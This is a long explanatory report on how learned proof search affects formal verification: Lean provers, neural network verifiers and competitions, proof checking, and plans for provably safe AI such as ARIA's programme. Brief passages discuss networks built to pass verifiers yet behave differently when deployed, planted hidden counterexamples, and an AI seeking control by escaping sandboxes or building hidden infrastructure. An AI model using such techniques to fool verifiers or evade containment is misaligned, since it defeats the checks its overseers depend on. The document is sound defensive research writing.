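*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with a 2026 version of Mathlib, although the model's developers had used one from August 2024. In a set of the model's failed proofs, 93 per cent of the names that the newer library did not recognise had been valid in the older one. Thirty of the problem statements used a notation for sums that the newer library no longer accepts, so all 6,360 attempts at them failed, regardless of what the provers wrote.

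Giving a model Lean's error messages can fix some of these failures. The general-purpose model Qwen3.6-27B wrote 50 of its 167 failed proofs in the syntax of Lean 3, the previous version of the language. It solved 8 of those 50 problems when given only its failed proof, and 25 when also given Lean's error message. A team could instead keep using the older version of Lean that its prover was trained on, but it would miss later bug fixes, including those in the kernel.

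Li and Li also found that showing a prover its own failed proof can make it solve fewer problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 35 of 137 problems when the prompt mentioned only that an earlier attempt had failed. When the prompt included the failed proof, it solved 14, and 61 per cent of its new attempts were exact copies of the old one. A failed proof of a different theorem did little harm. Stronger models may be less prone to this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more algebra problems with a record of its failed attempts than without one.

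### Unfamiliar subject matter

None of the systems tested on MathAdv solved any of its topology problems. Goedel-Prover-V2, the best of the specialised provers, solved 22 per cent of the benchmark and did best in number theory and linear algebra. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it did better in these subjects because it was trained on formal and competition-style mathematics. Mathlib's uneven coverage may also contribute, since a proof is harder to write when the library has few lemmas on the subject.

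Models can often identify a useful theorem or strategy but can't turn it into a Lean proof. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 83 per cent of multiple-choice questions about which theorem or strategy would be most useful for a problem, but it proved only 11 per cent of the theorems in Lean.

One reason is that models recall library lemmas incorrectly. According to *FATE* (2025), a benchmark for advanced algebra, they get the name, conclusion or argument order of existing lemmas wrong. *Construction-Verification* (2026), a benchmark for applied mathematics, describes a model's attempt to finish a proof about convex sets with `convexHull_eq_sInter`, a lemma that does not exist. The paper concludes that models rely on memorised patterns and won't transfer well to new subjects and libraries. LeanDojo's novel-premises split was also designed to expose this weakness.

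That conclusion may be too pessimistic for agents that can look up names. Codex, a coding agent that used GPT-5.4 and could search the library and read Lean's error messages, proved 21 MathAdv problems that the model failed to prove alone. Most of the successful proofs were short, and agents did worse when a problem needed a new argument with several steps.

### Do current models have the same weaknesses?

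Most of the evidence on rewording comes from small open provers released in 2025. The general-purpose models in these studies, such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, are also well behind the best models of late 2026. None of the studies measured success invariance in the newer models.

Claude's computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis show that the best models can now work through thousands of lemmas that were in no library. An agent can also restate a lemma when it can't prove the first version, which does informally what a rewriting ensemble does. But a finished proof doesn't show how much longer the search would have taken with different wording or definitions. Wording may still affect current models by making the search longer instead of making it fail.

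### Which systems get verified

These failures affect which systems and properties get verified, although they don't cause Lean to accept anything false. Suppose two AI systems are equally safe, and each needs proofs of 20 true properties. One uses familiar definitions, so a prover finds each proof with probability 0.99. For the other, the probability is 0.9. If the searches are independent, the first system has an 82 per cent chance of getting all its proofs, and the second has a 12 per cent chance. A rule requiring all 20 proofs would strongly favour the first system, although it is no safer.

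Such a rule would encourage developers to build systems that provers handle well, which could be good if it led to simpler designs. But developers would also have a reason to choose properties that are easy to prove over ones that matter more, and someone who wanted a rival's system to fail could choose a difficult wording.

People might also overestimate the danger when a prover finds no proof. Suppose 90 per cent of the properties a team wants to prove are true, and its prover finds proofs for 80 per cent of the true ones. A property without a proof still has a 64 per cent chance of being true. If the prover finds proofs for only 6 per cent of the true ones, as in the *TaoBench* exercises with the most definitions, that chance is 89 per cent, almost the same as the 90 per cent before the search.

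The statement itself may also be faulty. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total, and found 398 defects that a machine could certify, including theorems with counterexamples, which no prover could have proved. Before treating a missing proof as a warning, a team can check that the library version suits the prover, try other wordings and have the prover attempt to disprove the statement.

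## What role do learned guesses play in verifying neural networks?

Learned models help neural network verifiers choose which case to examine next, and they supply candidate functions for proofs about control systems. In published tests, learned rules for choosing cases needed 6 to 60 per cent less work than the best hand-made rule, although the leading verifier still uses a hand-made one. The bigger difference from Lean is that most verifiers report that a property holds without giving a proof that anyone could check.

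### Bounding a network's output

Verifying a neural network usually means proving that for every input x in a region C, the output f(x) stays in an allowed set S. For an image classifier, C might contain every image that differs from a given photo by at most ε in each pixel, and S might contain every output that ranks the correct label first.

Most of these networks use ReLU units, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is active if its input z is positive and inactive if z is negative. Once we know the state of every unit, the network is a linear formula and the property is easy to check. But a network with N units can have up to 2ᴺ combinations of states, so verifiers work with bounds instead.

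For x between −1 and 1, the tiny network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never outputs more than 1, but interval bounds only prove that y is at most 2. They calculate the range of each unit separately. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the upper bounds add up to 2, even though the two units are never active together.

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds the output in each. Here, one split on the sign of x is enough to prove that y is at most 1. If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(−x) is 0 and y is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) is 0 and y is again at most 1.

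Now suppose the network has another unit, ReLU(w), which doesn't affect y. Splitting on the sign of w gives two cases, and the bound in each is still 2. The verifier then has to split each case on x, so it examines four cases instead of two. Ten such useless splits at the start would produce 2,048 cases.

A linear relaxation gives tighter bounds by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

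```
max(0, z)  ≤  ReLU(z)  ≤  u (z − l) / (u − l)
```

In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. They add up to 1, which proves the property without a split.

The best split depends on the property being verified as well as the network. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) uses the network f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(2x₁), with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Its output is never above 0, but the relaxation only shows that it is at most 2/3. Proving this upper bound of 0 takes two cases when splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂, and three when starting with the sign of x₁. To check whether f can fall to −0.5, it's better to start with x₁, because f is 0 whenever x₁ is negative, which rules out half the input region.

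If the bounds are correct, a bad split can't make a false property look true, because the two cases together always cover every possibility.

### Hand-made and learned rules for splitting

The most thorough rule, strong branching, tries every possible split, computes the new bounds and picks the best. It needs few splits, but choosing each one takes a lot of computation. A popular hand-designed rule called BaBSR instead estimates the improvement with a formula that is quick to compute. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) uses BaBSR to shortlist splits, then tries each one.

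Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching. Its graph has the same units and connections as the network under test, and it gives every undecided unit a score. The training data ranks splits by how much they improve the bounds. If the aim is to prove that an output is at least 0, the current lower bound is L (a negative number), and the two cases after the split have lower bounds L₁ and L₂, then the improvement is

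```
m = ( min(L₁, 0) + min(L₂, 0) − 2L ) / (−2L)
```

To apply this to the first example, we restate the property as 1 − y ≥ 0. The interval bound gives L = −1. Splitting on x raises both bounds to 0, so m = 1, the maximum. Splitting on w leaves both at −1, so m = 0.

Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning instead. Their model first imitated several hand-made rules and then trained inside Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors. The penalty for a split grew with the number of further splits needed to settle the resulting cases. They tested the model on ACAS Xu, 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions.

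| Test | Measure | Best hand-made rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Kumar, easy properties | Branches | 579 | 286 |
| Lu and Kumar, medium | Branches | 1,405 | 583 |
| Lu and Kumar, hard | Branches | 2,494 | 995 |
| Lu and Kumar, wider network | Branches | 843 | 387 |
| Lu and Kumar, deeper network | Branches | 417 | 209 |
| Swisa and Katz, safety of ACAS Xu | Seconds | 771 | 693 |
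| Swisa and Katz, robustness of ACAS Xu | Seconds | 349 | 328 |

All figures are averages per property. Lu and Kumar trained their model mainly on easy properties of one small network, so the savings on harder properties and larger networks show that it generalized. But they chose the test properties by how long BaBSR took on them, which may make BaBSR look worse than it would on a neutral sample.

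The gains in the newer experiment are much smaller. The learned rule left 23 safety queries unsolved after an hour, compared with 25 for BaBSR. It also needed more steps than two of the three hand-made rules, though it took less time. Training took about two hours per model and used 5 per cent of the queries, so the method makes most sense for a team that has to check the same network many times.

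Learned rules can also fail badly. Lu and Kumar found that a few poor splits early on can greatly increase the total number of branches. Each split produces two cases that usually resemble the original, so the model tends to repeat its mistake in both. They therefore used a hand-made rule whenever the model's split improved the bounds by less than a set amount. Updating the model after each such failure reduced the average number of branches for hard properties from 995 to 814.

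Better hand-made rules may achieve similar savings without any training. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that tries each shortlisted split and then a further split below it, but only near the start of the search, where a mistake does the most harm. In α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that runs on graphics processors, the rule cut the average time by 15 to 24 per cent compared with FSB, the standard rule, but solved only two more problems. In Marabou, another verifier, it raised the number solved on one benchmark from 30 to 47. The extra computation reduced the time for one hard problem from 538 seconds to 66, but raised it for an easy one from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

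Davis and colleagues note that learned rules need training in advance and are usually specific to the kind of data they were trained on. They suggest combining the approaches by using a learned model to produce the shortlist.

### Networks that supply the certificate

In control engineering, a neural network can supply the key idea of a proof. Suppose a controller moves a device from position x to −x/2 at every step, and we want to prove that the device settles at 0. We can do so by finding a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step.

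The function V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) works because each step halves its value. The function V(x) = ReLU(x) + 3 ReLU(−x) fails, though it might look just as good, because its value rises from 1 at position 1 to 1.5 at the next position, −0.5.

For realistic systems, engineers train a network to represent V and have a verifier check the conditions for every state in a region. A barrier function works similarly for safety. It marks out a set of states, and the verifier checks that all of them are safe and that no step leads out of the set. In both cases, a wrong guess leads to a counterexample or a timeout, and engineers can train the network further on the counterexamples.

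The annual neural network verification competition includes both kinds of certificate. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on 80 questions about a Lyapunov function for a drone that moves in two dimensions. The two best verifiers proved 68 and refuted 12. On 12 questions about safety certificates, three verifiers proved six and refuted six. The set includes certificates from before their final round of training, so this result doesn't mean that half of all finished certificates are wrong.

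These systems are small, with two to six inputs. In the drone benchmark, a small neural network also approximates the drone's physics, so the proof covers only that approximation. Dalrymple and colleagues' world models have the same limitation.

### Guessing how a network works

A correct guess about a network's inner workings can also shorten a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this on small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. The aim is to prove a lower bound on accuracy, such as "this model is right on at least 90 per cent of lists".

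Running the model on every list gives its exact accuracy, but the number of lists grows quickly. There are already 16.8 million lists of four numbers when each number has 64 possible values. Suppose a researcher believes that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A program can then check how much more strongly the model attends to each number than to each smaller one, which takes only a few thousand comparisons, and calculate how much the rest of the model could interfere.

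*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A verifier program takes the model's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. The program must be correct for any explanation, so a wrong explanation gives a weak bound, not a false one. A good explanation gives a strong bound with little computation, so the quality of the bound is also a test of the explanation.

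The main obstacle is compounding structureless errors, as the 2024 paper calls them. Real weights never match an explanation exactly, and the differences have no pattern that a short proof could use, so the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. With 100 errors of size 0.01, the worst case is a total of 1, whereas errors with random signs would typically add up to about 0.1. The paper suggests replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case, but those would not be proofs in the usual sense.

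Later work applied the method to other toy problems. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses it to compare rival explanations of networks trained on operations from group theory, a branch of algebra, and argues that the earlier explanations didn't fully account for the networks' behaviour. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explores getting the explanation from a sparse crosscoder, a second network trained to break the model's activity into features shared across layers. That would automate part of the guessing.

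### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026, up from eight teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the problems and scored 2,344 of 2,400 possible points.

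Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points, solved 92 per cent and received no penalties for wrong answers. Its developers had created it within the previous two months, using the coding agent Claude Code.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, shows how much branching matters. It looks for a counterexample, computes bounds once, and stops without branching if neither settles the question. It solved 46 per cent of the problems.

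The competition's networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of them.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function for a drone | 275 | 80 | 80 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
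| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most units in a known state. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but they use more complicated functions than ReLU, and the benchmark's designers removed the easy cases. Even VGG-16 is almost 3,000 times smaller than Qwen3.5-397B, the open-weight language model that Ye and colleagues used.

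The properties being checked are also modest. In the sentence benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the small network that classifies those numbers, so the proof does not cover the language model.

### Verdicts without proofs

Like Verus and z3, a neural network verifier can give a counterexample when it reports that a property is false, but it usually gives no proof to check when it reports that a property is true. VNN-COMP doesn't require proofs, and Ladner and colleagues describe them as a longer-term goal.

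The competition accepts a claim that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. A tool therefore gains points on average by claiming that a property holds if the claim is more than 94 per cent likely to be right. The threshold is lower if errors might go unnoticed.

SobolBox, one of the competition's entrants, samples many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if none of them violates it. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. The competition credited SobolBox with verifying 204 properties, although none of these results is a proof.

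The results on the vision transformers are harder to interpret. The tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold and got full credit, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. No tool found a counterexample, so nobody has shown that ACT was wrong. But Marabou also had a perfect score on this benchmark in 2023, and its result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, found a way to test such claims. They trained 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples:

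1. For half of the examples, they chose a random small change to the input and a wrong label.
2. They trained the network to give the wrong label for that exact input, but only by a small margin.
3. At the same time, they trained it to resist adversarial attacks, which search for counterexamples by changing the input step by step. This makes the planted counterexample hard to find.
4. They discarded any case where a stronger attack still found a counterexample, or where the planted one had not worked.

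If a verifier reports that one of these properties holds, it must have a bug. The test exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Passing it doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, since the test covers only certain kinds of network and property.

VNN-COMP 2026 included 60 problems of this type, on which NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one. Tools also receive penalties for missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every penalty means that a tool "proved" something false. Across the main track, NeuralSAT had 94 penalties and nnenum, an older verifier, had 58.

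Even a splitting rule can introduce errors if it does more than choose the next split. Davis and colleagues' method finds new bounds during its trial splits, and in Marabou they reuse these bounds as facts in the proof. They left this reuse out of α,β-CROWN because it would be unsound with the way that program computes bounds. Lean's kernel would catch such a mistake, but a verifier that produces no proof could return a wrong verdict.

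### Verifiers that write proofs

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers it close to infeasible to verify a mature neural network verifier directly. The alternative is to have the verifier write a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how this works in Marabou. The proof is a tree that records every split, and each final case comes with a short calculation showing that it contains no counterexample.

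For y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the tree has two final cases. In the case x ≥ 0, a counterexample would need y > 1, but y equals x and x is at most 1. Adding these constraints cancels x and y and leaves 1 > 1, which is impossible. The case x ≤ 0 works the same way. Farkas' lemma guarantees that any set of linear constraints with no solution has a weighted sum that gives a contradiction like this one. The verifier has to find the weights, after which the checker only has to compute the weighted sum.

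With such a proof, we no longer need to trust the splitting rule, learned or not. If a rounding error led Marabou to a wrong verdict, the check fails and the user gets a warning. The check can also fail when the verdict is right but the proof is faulty.

But Marabou's checker is a C++ program subject to rounding errors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved the mathematics behind it, including Farkas' lemma. According to *PICID* (2025), this is the only formally verified checker for such proofs, and it works only for small networks because it doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use.

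Writing proofs also slows the verifier down. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this to the large amount of memory the proofs take up and to the optimisations the verifier has to turn off because the proof format can't express them. A bad splitting rule makes the proof longer by adding extra cases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports removing 37 to 82 per cent of a proof on average, which cut the checking time by 30 to 88 per cent.

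### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

A correct proof may not apply to the network that people run. Proofs usually treat weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

Someone can deliberately exploit floating-point error in verification. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents counterexamples to properties that two verifiers had reported as true. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic, so a network can behave well under the verifier's assumptions and differently once deployed. All the tested verifiers were vulnerable.

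Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact output, from practical soundness, which concerns the output on the machine in use. They argue that practical soundness takes much more computation. A team could reduce the gap by fixing the hardware and software in advance and including their rounding in the property, but the proof would then cover only that setup.

For the same reason, the organisers of VNN-COMP have had to settle what counts as a counterexample. Since 2026, they have run each proposed counterexample on a fixed version of the software. If it violates the property exactly, it refutes any tool's claim to have proved the property. If it only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found it still gets full points, but so does a tool that reported the property as true.

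## How far do plans for provably safe AI depend on learned proof search?

Plans for provably safe AI depend heavily on learned proof search for speed and scale, because people could never write that many proofs by hand. Mistakes in the search won't lead to invalid proofs being accepted, as long as a sound checker examines every proof. The strongest evidence so far that AI can supply proofs in bulk came in October 2026, when Claude proved that 239 programs never crash. But a plan for safe AI also needs a world model and a specification, and no proof checker can determine whether those are right.

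### What the proposals ask of AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI to run only as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Chips and operating systems would not run anything else. Suppose a terrorist group wants an AI to design a deadly virus and drones to spread it. Under the plan, the design software would produce nothing without a proof of safety, the DNA synthesis machine would not start, and the drones would not fly.

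They divide the production of such code into four steps:

1. Discover the necessary algorithms and knowledge. Machine learning already does this better than people for many tasks, such as translation, but it stores the result in a form nobody can read.
2. Write the specification. People keep this job, with help from AI.
3. Write code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

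In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones. People had completed both for seL4, the core of an operating system, but only with enormous effort, so the plan needs AI to do the same work quickly and in bulk. As evidence that it would, they cited the improvement from one AI system that proved 56.5 per cent of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020 to another that proved 82.6 per cent in 2022.

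The finished code would generally be ordinary code rather than a neural network, because the plans' proponents consider language models too messy to verify. An AI would write the code directly, or researchers would work out how a trained network does its task and have AI turn that into code. The second route is a long way off. Researchers have built proofs from explanations of toy networks, such as one that finds the largest number in a list, but a chatbot does far more than that.

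Dalrymple and colleagues require less. They allow the AI system to remain a neural network, and they also accept a bound on the probability of harm, so a failed search for a proof weakens the guarantee but doesn't remove it.

The weaker guarantees can be much weaker, though. If a system passes 3,000 random tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A system that takes a million actions a day could still fail almost 1,000 times a day. The figure also holds only if real use resembles the tests, which is unlikely if someone is looking for inputs that cause harm.

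### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a programme that tries to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's funding as £59 million. Dalrymple launched it and is now its technical advisor, and Nora Ammann has taken over as director.

The original 2024 plan aimed to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper, a system that blocks any AI output that lacks the required guarantee.

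Since then ARIA has changed course twice. In late 2025 it cancelled plans to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. ARIA (2025) explains that it would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. So far the decision looks sound, since less than a year later a general-purpose model wrote the proofs for the 239 programs.

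ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on software that controls physical equipment and made cybersecurity its priority. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA also admits that it had hoped high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that this hope proved wrong.

As of December 2026, eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million to test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android phones. The earlier projects on physical systems will run to their scheduled end, and the programme finishes at the end of 2027.

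Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. Ammann cites an American military research project in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Larger systems took disproportionately more effort to verify, an obstacle that AI might remove. But focusing on cybersecurity also moves the programme towards problems where the environment is easy to describe. Manuals specify what processors and operating systems do, while a power grid's behaviour also depends on the weather and its customers.

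### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to part of the library. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude turned tests like these into theorems.

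According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, the theorem for each entry point states that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

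Attempting a proof can expose a bug that tests miss. Suppose a library crashes only if a four-byte field in the input has one particular value. A million random inputs have a 0.02 per cent chance of including it. Real fuzz tests do better because they track which parts of the code each input reaches, but they can still miss the value. A proof that the library never crashes has to cover every value, so an attempt at one would fail at the value that causes the crash.

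OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, says that Claude found hundreds of bugs during the work, all of which fuzz testing had missed. In one case, certain inputs made libexpat, a library that reads XML files, write past the end of its allotted memory. Claude also wrote patches, so some of the theorems are about the repaired code and not the version people had installed.

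Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, about ten times the 17 million lines of the original Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The Lean model of Amazon's Cedar has 3.4 lines of proof per line of the model, although one line of Lean does far more than one machine instruction.

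Rocq's kernel checked all of these lines, and the project took a few weeks. Anthropic notes that formal verification used to require years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most software. Tegmark and Omohundro were counting on this reduction in effort for their fourth step.

The figure of 239 counts only successes, and Claude couldn't prove some other targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those, along with the proofs for programs that needed no repairs, and has invited others to check them. The theorems cover only the chosen entry points, so a library can still have bugs elsewhere. A program that ignored its input and stopped at once would also satisfy the theorem, because a program can exit normally without giving the right answer.

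A stronger requirement is possible if someone has already specified the right answer. For example, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library follows the published standard for its data format.

The proofs are also limited by how they model the computer. They treat each program as a single thread of instructions on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux, so they don't cover bugs that occur when two threads interfere with each other. Because the theorems are about the compiler's output, a faulty compiler can't invalidate them, but the same library compiled for another processor needs a new proof.

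The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. Most computers in use have other processors, often x86. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the two companies believe is the first published machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux. They too combined leading AI models with expert guidance. The dependence on a model of Linux is harder to remove, because a proof about a running program always needs some description of the system it runs on.

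### A verified program can still run an unsafe model

None of these theorems is about the behaviour of an AI system. Claude wrote the proofs, but their subject is ordinary software.

If Claude proved the same property for the software that runs a language model, the theorem would guarantee that the software never crashes, whatever the user types. The theorem would still be true if the model explained how to make a nerve agent, because the program would still exit normally. Proving that the model never gives such an explanation would require a formal definition of dangerous help, which nobody has. It would also require reasoning about hundreds of billions of weights, while current neural network verifiers check much simpler requirements on networks thousands of times smaller.

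Ordinary verified software can still improve safety by controlling what a model can do. An AI agent works through programs that grant access to files, check passwords and keep it inside a sandbox. Proofs about those programs make it harder for the agent to break out, or for a thief to steal its weights. Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting with such tasks, and Omohundro has since said that he focuses on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI.

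Critics reply that an AI system trying to take control could avoid the protected infrastructure and build its own hidden one. Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem. His long-term solution requires all AI systems to run on a single proved infrastructure, and he expects the period before it exists to be the most dangerous. Better proof search would make that infrastructure cheaper to build, but can't make every government and company use it.

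### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these plans, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and a proof can only be about rules someone has written down.

A controller keeps a tank of water from going above 80 degrees. Once a minute it measures the temperature, then turns the heater off if the water is at 79 degrees or more and on if it is cooler. The world model assumes that the water warms by at most 1 degree a minute with the heater on and never warms with the heater off. The proof is easy. If the water is below 79 degrees at one measurement, it is below 80 at the next. If it is between 79 and 80, the heater goes off and the temperature can't rise.

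Now somebody fills the tank only halfway, and the water warms by 2 degrees a minute. It can go from 78.5 to 80.5 degrees between two measurements. The proof is still valid, and any kernel would accept it. A better prover would not have helped, because the theorem follows from the assumptions and one of them is false.

Omohundro replies to Dickson that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, consisting of the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. Each branch of engineering also has its own models and design rules, and some researchers are already translating those of their own fields into Lean. He argues that no one has to verify every possible system, because engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are feasible.

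His first point is weaker than it sounds. Even if the fundamental laws are complete, nobody can calculate from them how a power station or a virus will behave. Engineers use approximations that vary by application, and they take many of the numbers from experiments. Whether an approximation is good enough in a particular case is an empirical question that can't be settled with a proof assistant.

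The point about design is stronger, because a cautious model is often enough for engineers, even if it isn't accurate. If the model of the tank allowed the water to warm by up to 3 degrees a minute, the controller would have to turn the heater off at 77 degrees, and the half-full tank would stay below 80. The drawback is that the water can't get as hot in normal use.

Software can also compare the model with reality while the system runs. Ammann's plans include this kind of monitoring, as well as designs in which a backup controller takes over from the main one. In the half-full tank, the water would warm by 2 degrees in the first minute. A monitor could detect that the model doesn't allow this and shut off the heater long before the water was hot.

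Both remedies work for the tank because we know what could go wrong and the error shows up before it does any harm. They are much less useful for a new molecule, because nobody knows how large the safety margin for its effects on the human body should be, and the first sign that the model is wrong could be an illness. So Dickson's objection is more convincing for the threats that worry Tegmark and Omohundro most than for machines with a few well-understood parts.

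Building a world model also still takes a lot of human work. In an ARIA project on medicine supply chains, a team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, then built a library and mathematical models of how supply chains operate. AI can help write down what these people know, but someone has to interview them first.

### What should the theorem state?

Some requirements are much easier to specify than others. Tegmark and Omohundro think it's quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A system proven to meet that requirement would still admit an intruder who tricked an employee into giving up a password, because the password is valid. They also mention that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years, during which a proof that the lock opened only for the correct code would have been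 valid.

Requirements about harm to others are even harder to prove. Suppose a program may send requests to a database on another computer, and a certain sequence of normal requests triggers an unknown bug there. To prove that the program never causes this kind of damage, we would need a description of the other computer, including the bug, and of everything else the program can reach. A requirement about the program's own behaviour, such as sending only certain types of request, is much easier to prove, but it doesn't rule out the damage. Similarly, proving that synthetic DNA won't harm people would require a description of the human body.

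Tegmark and Omohundro would leave specifications to people and have AI help them look for gaps. That makes the specification a bottleneck when everything else gets faster. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that this has already happened. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, so they have an interest in the matter, but their example is a good one. The head of Claude Code at Anthropic had Claude formalise some of the company's own software, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way of finding bugs, but point out that it doesn't prove the software correct, because the AI also wrote the model and the requirements.

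Setting a limit on the acceptable probability of a disaster is a political choice, and Ammann wants ARIA to fund research on how the people affected can take part in it. This problem is only partly technical, and finding proofs faster does not help solve it.

### Which mistakes the checker catches

The table shows how much each part of a plan for provably safe AI relies on AI, and what happens if the AI gets that part wrong.

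| Part of the plan | What AI contributes | Result of a mistake | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Most of the work | Lost time, or no proof | The kernel |
| Code | Often all of it | No valid proof exists | The kernel, if the specification is right |
| World model | Drafts, or a model learned from data | A valid proof about the wrong world | Experiments, monitoring, expert review |
| Specification | Drafts and criticism | A valid proof of the wrong requirement | Human review and tests |
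| Match between the proof and the running system | Little so far | A valid proof about a different system | Secure hardware, trusted records |

The last row is easy to forget. Ammann points out that a regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in question.

Better proof search therefore affects how many systems are certified more than how far we can trust each certificate. Suppose developers want to certify 100 systems, and all 100 theorems can be proved, but 10 rest on a faulty world model or specification. A prover that finds half of the proofs produces 50 certificates, of which 5 are misleading on average. A perfect prover produces 100, of which 10 are misleading. The share is 10 per cent in both cases, but the perfect prover certifies twice as many unsafe systems.

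The share of misleading certificates can also be higher than 10 per cent, because a requirement that leaves out something important is often easier to prove. If the weaker prover proves all 10 faulty theorems and half of the other 90, then 10 of its 55 certificates, or about 18 per cent, are misleading. A perfect prover would lower the share only to 10 per cent. To lower it further, people have to find the faulty models and specifications.

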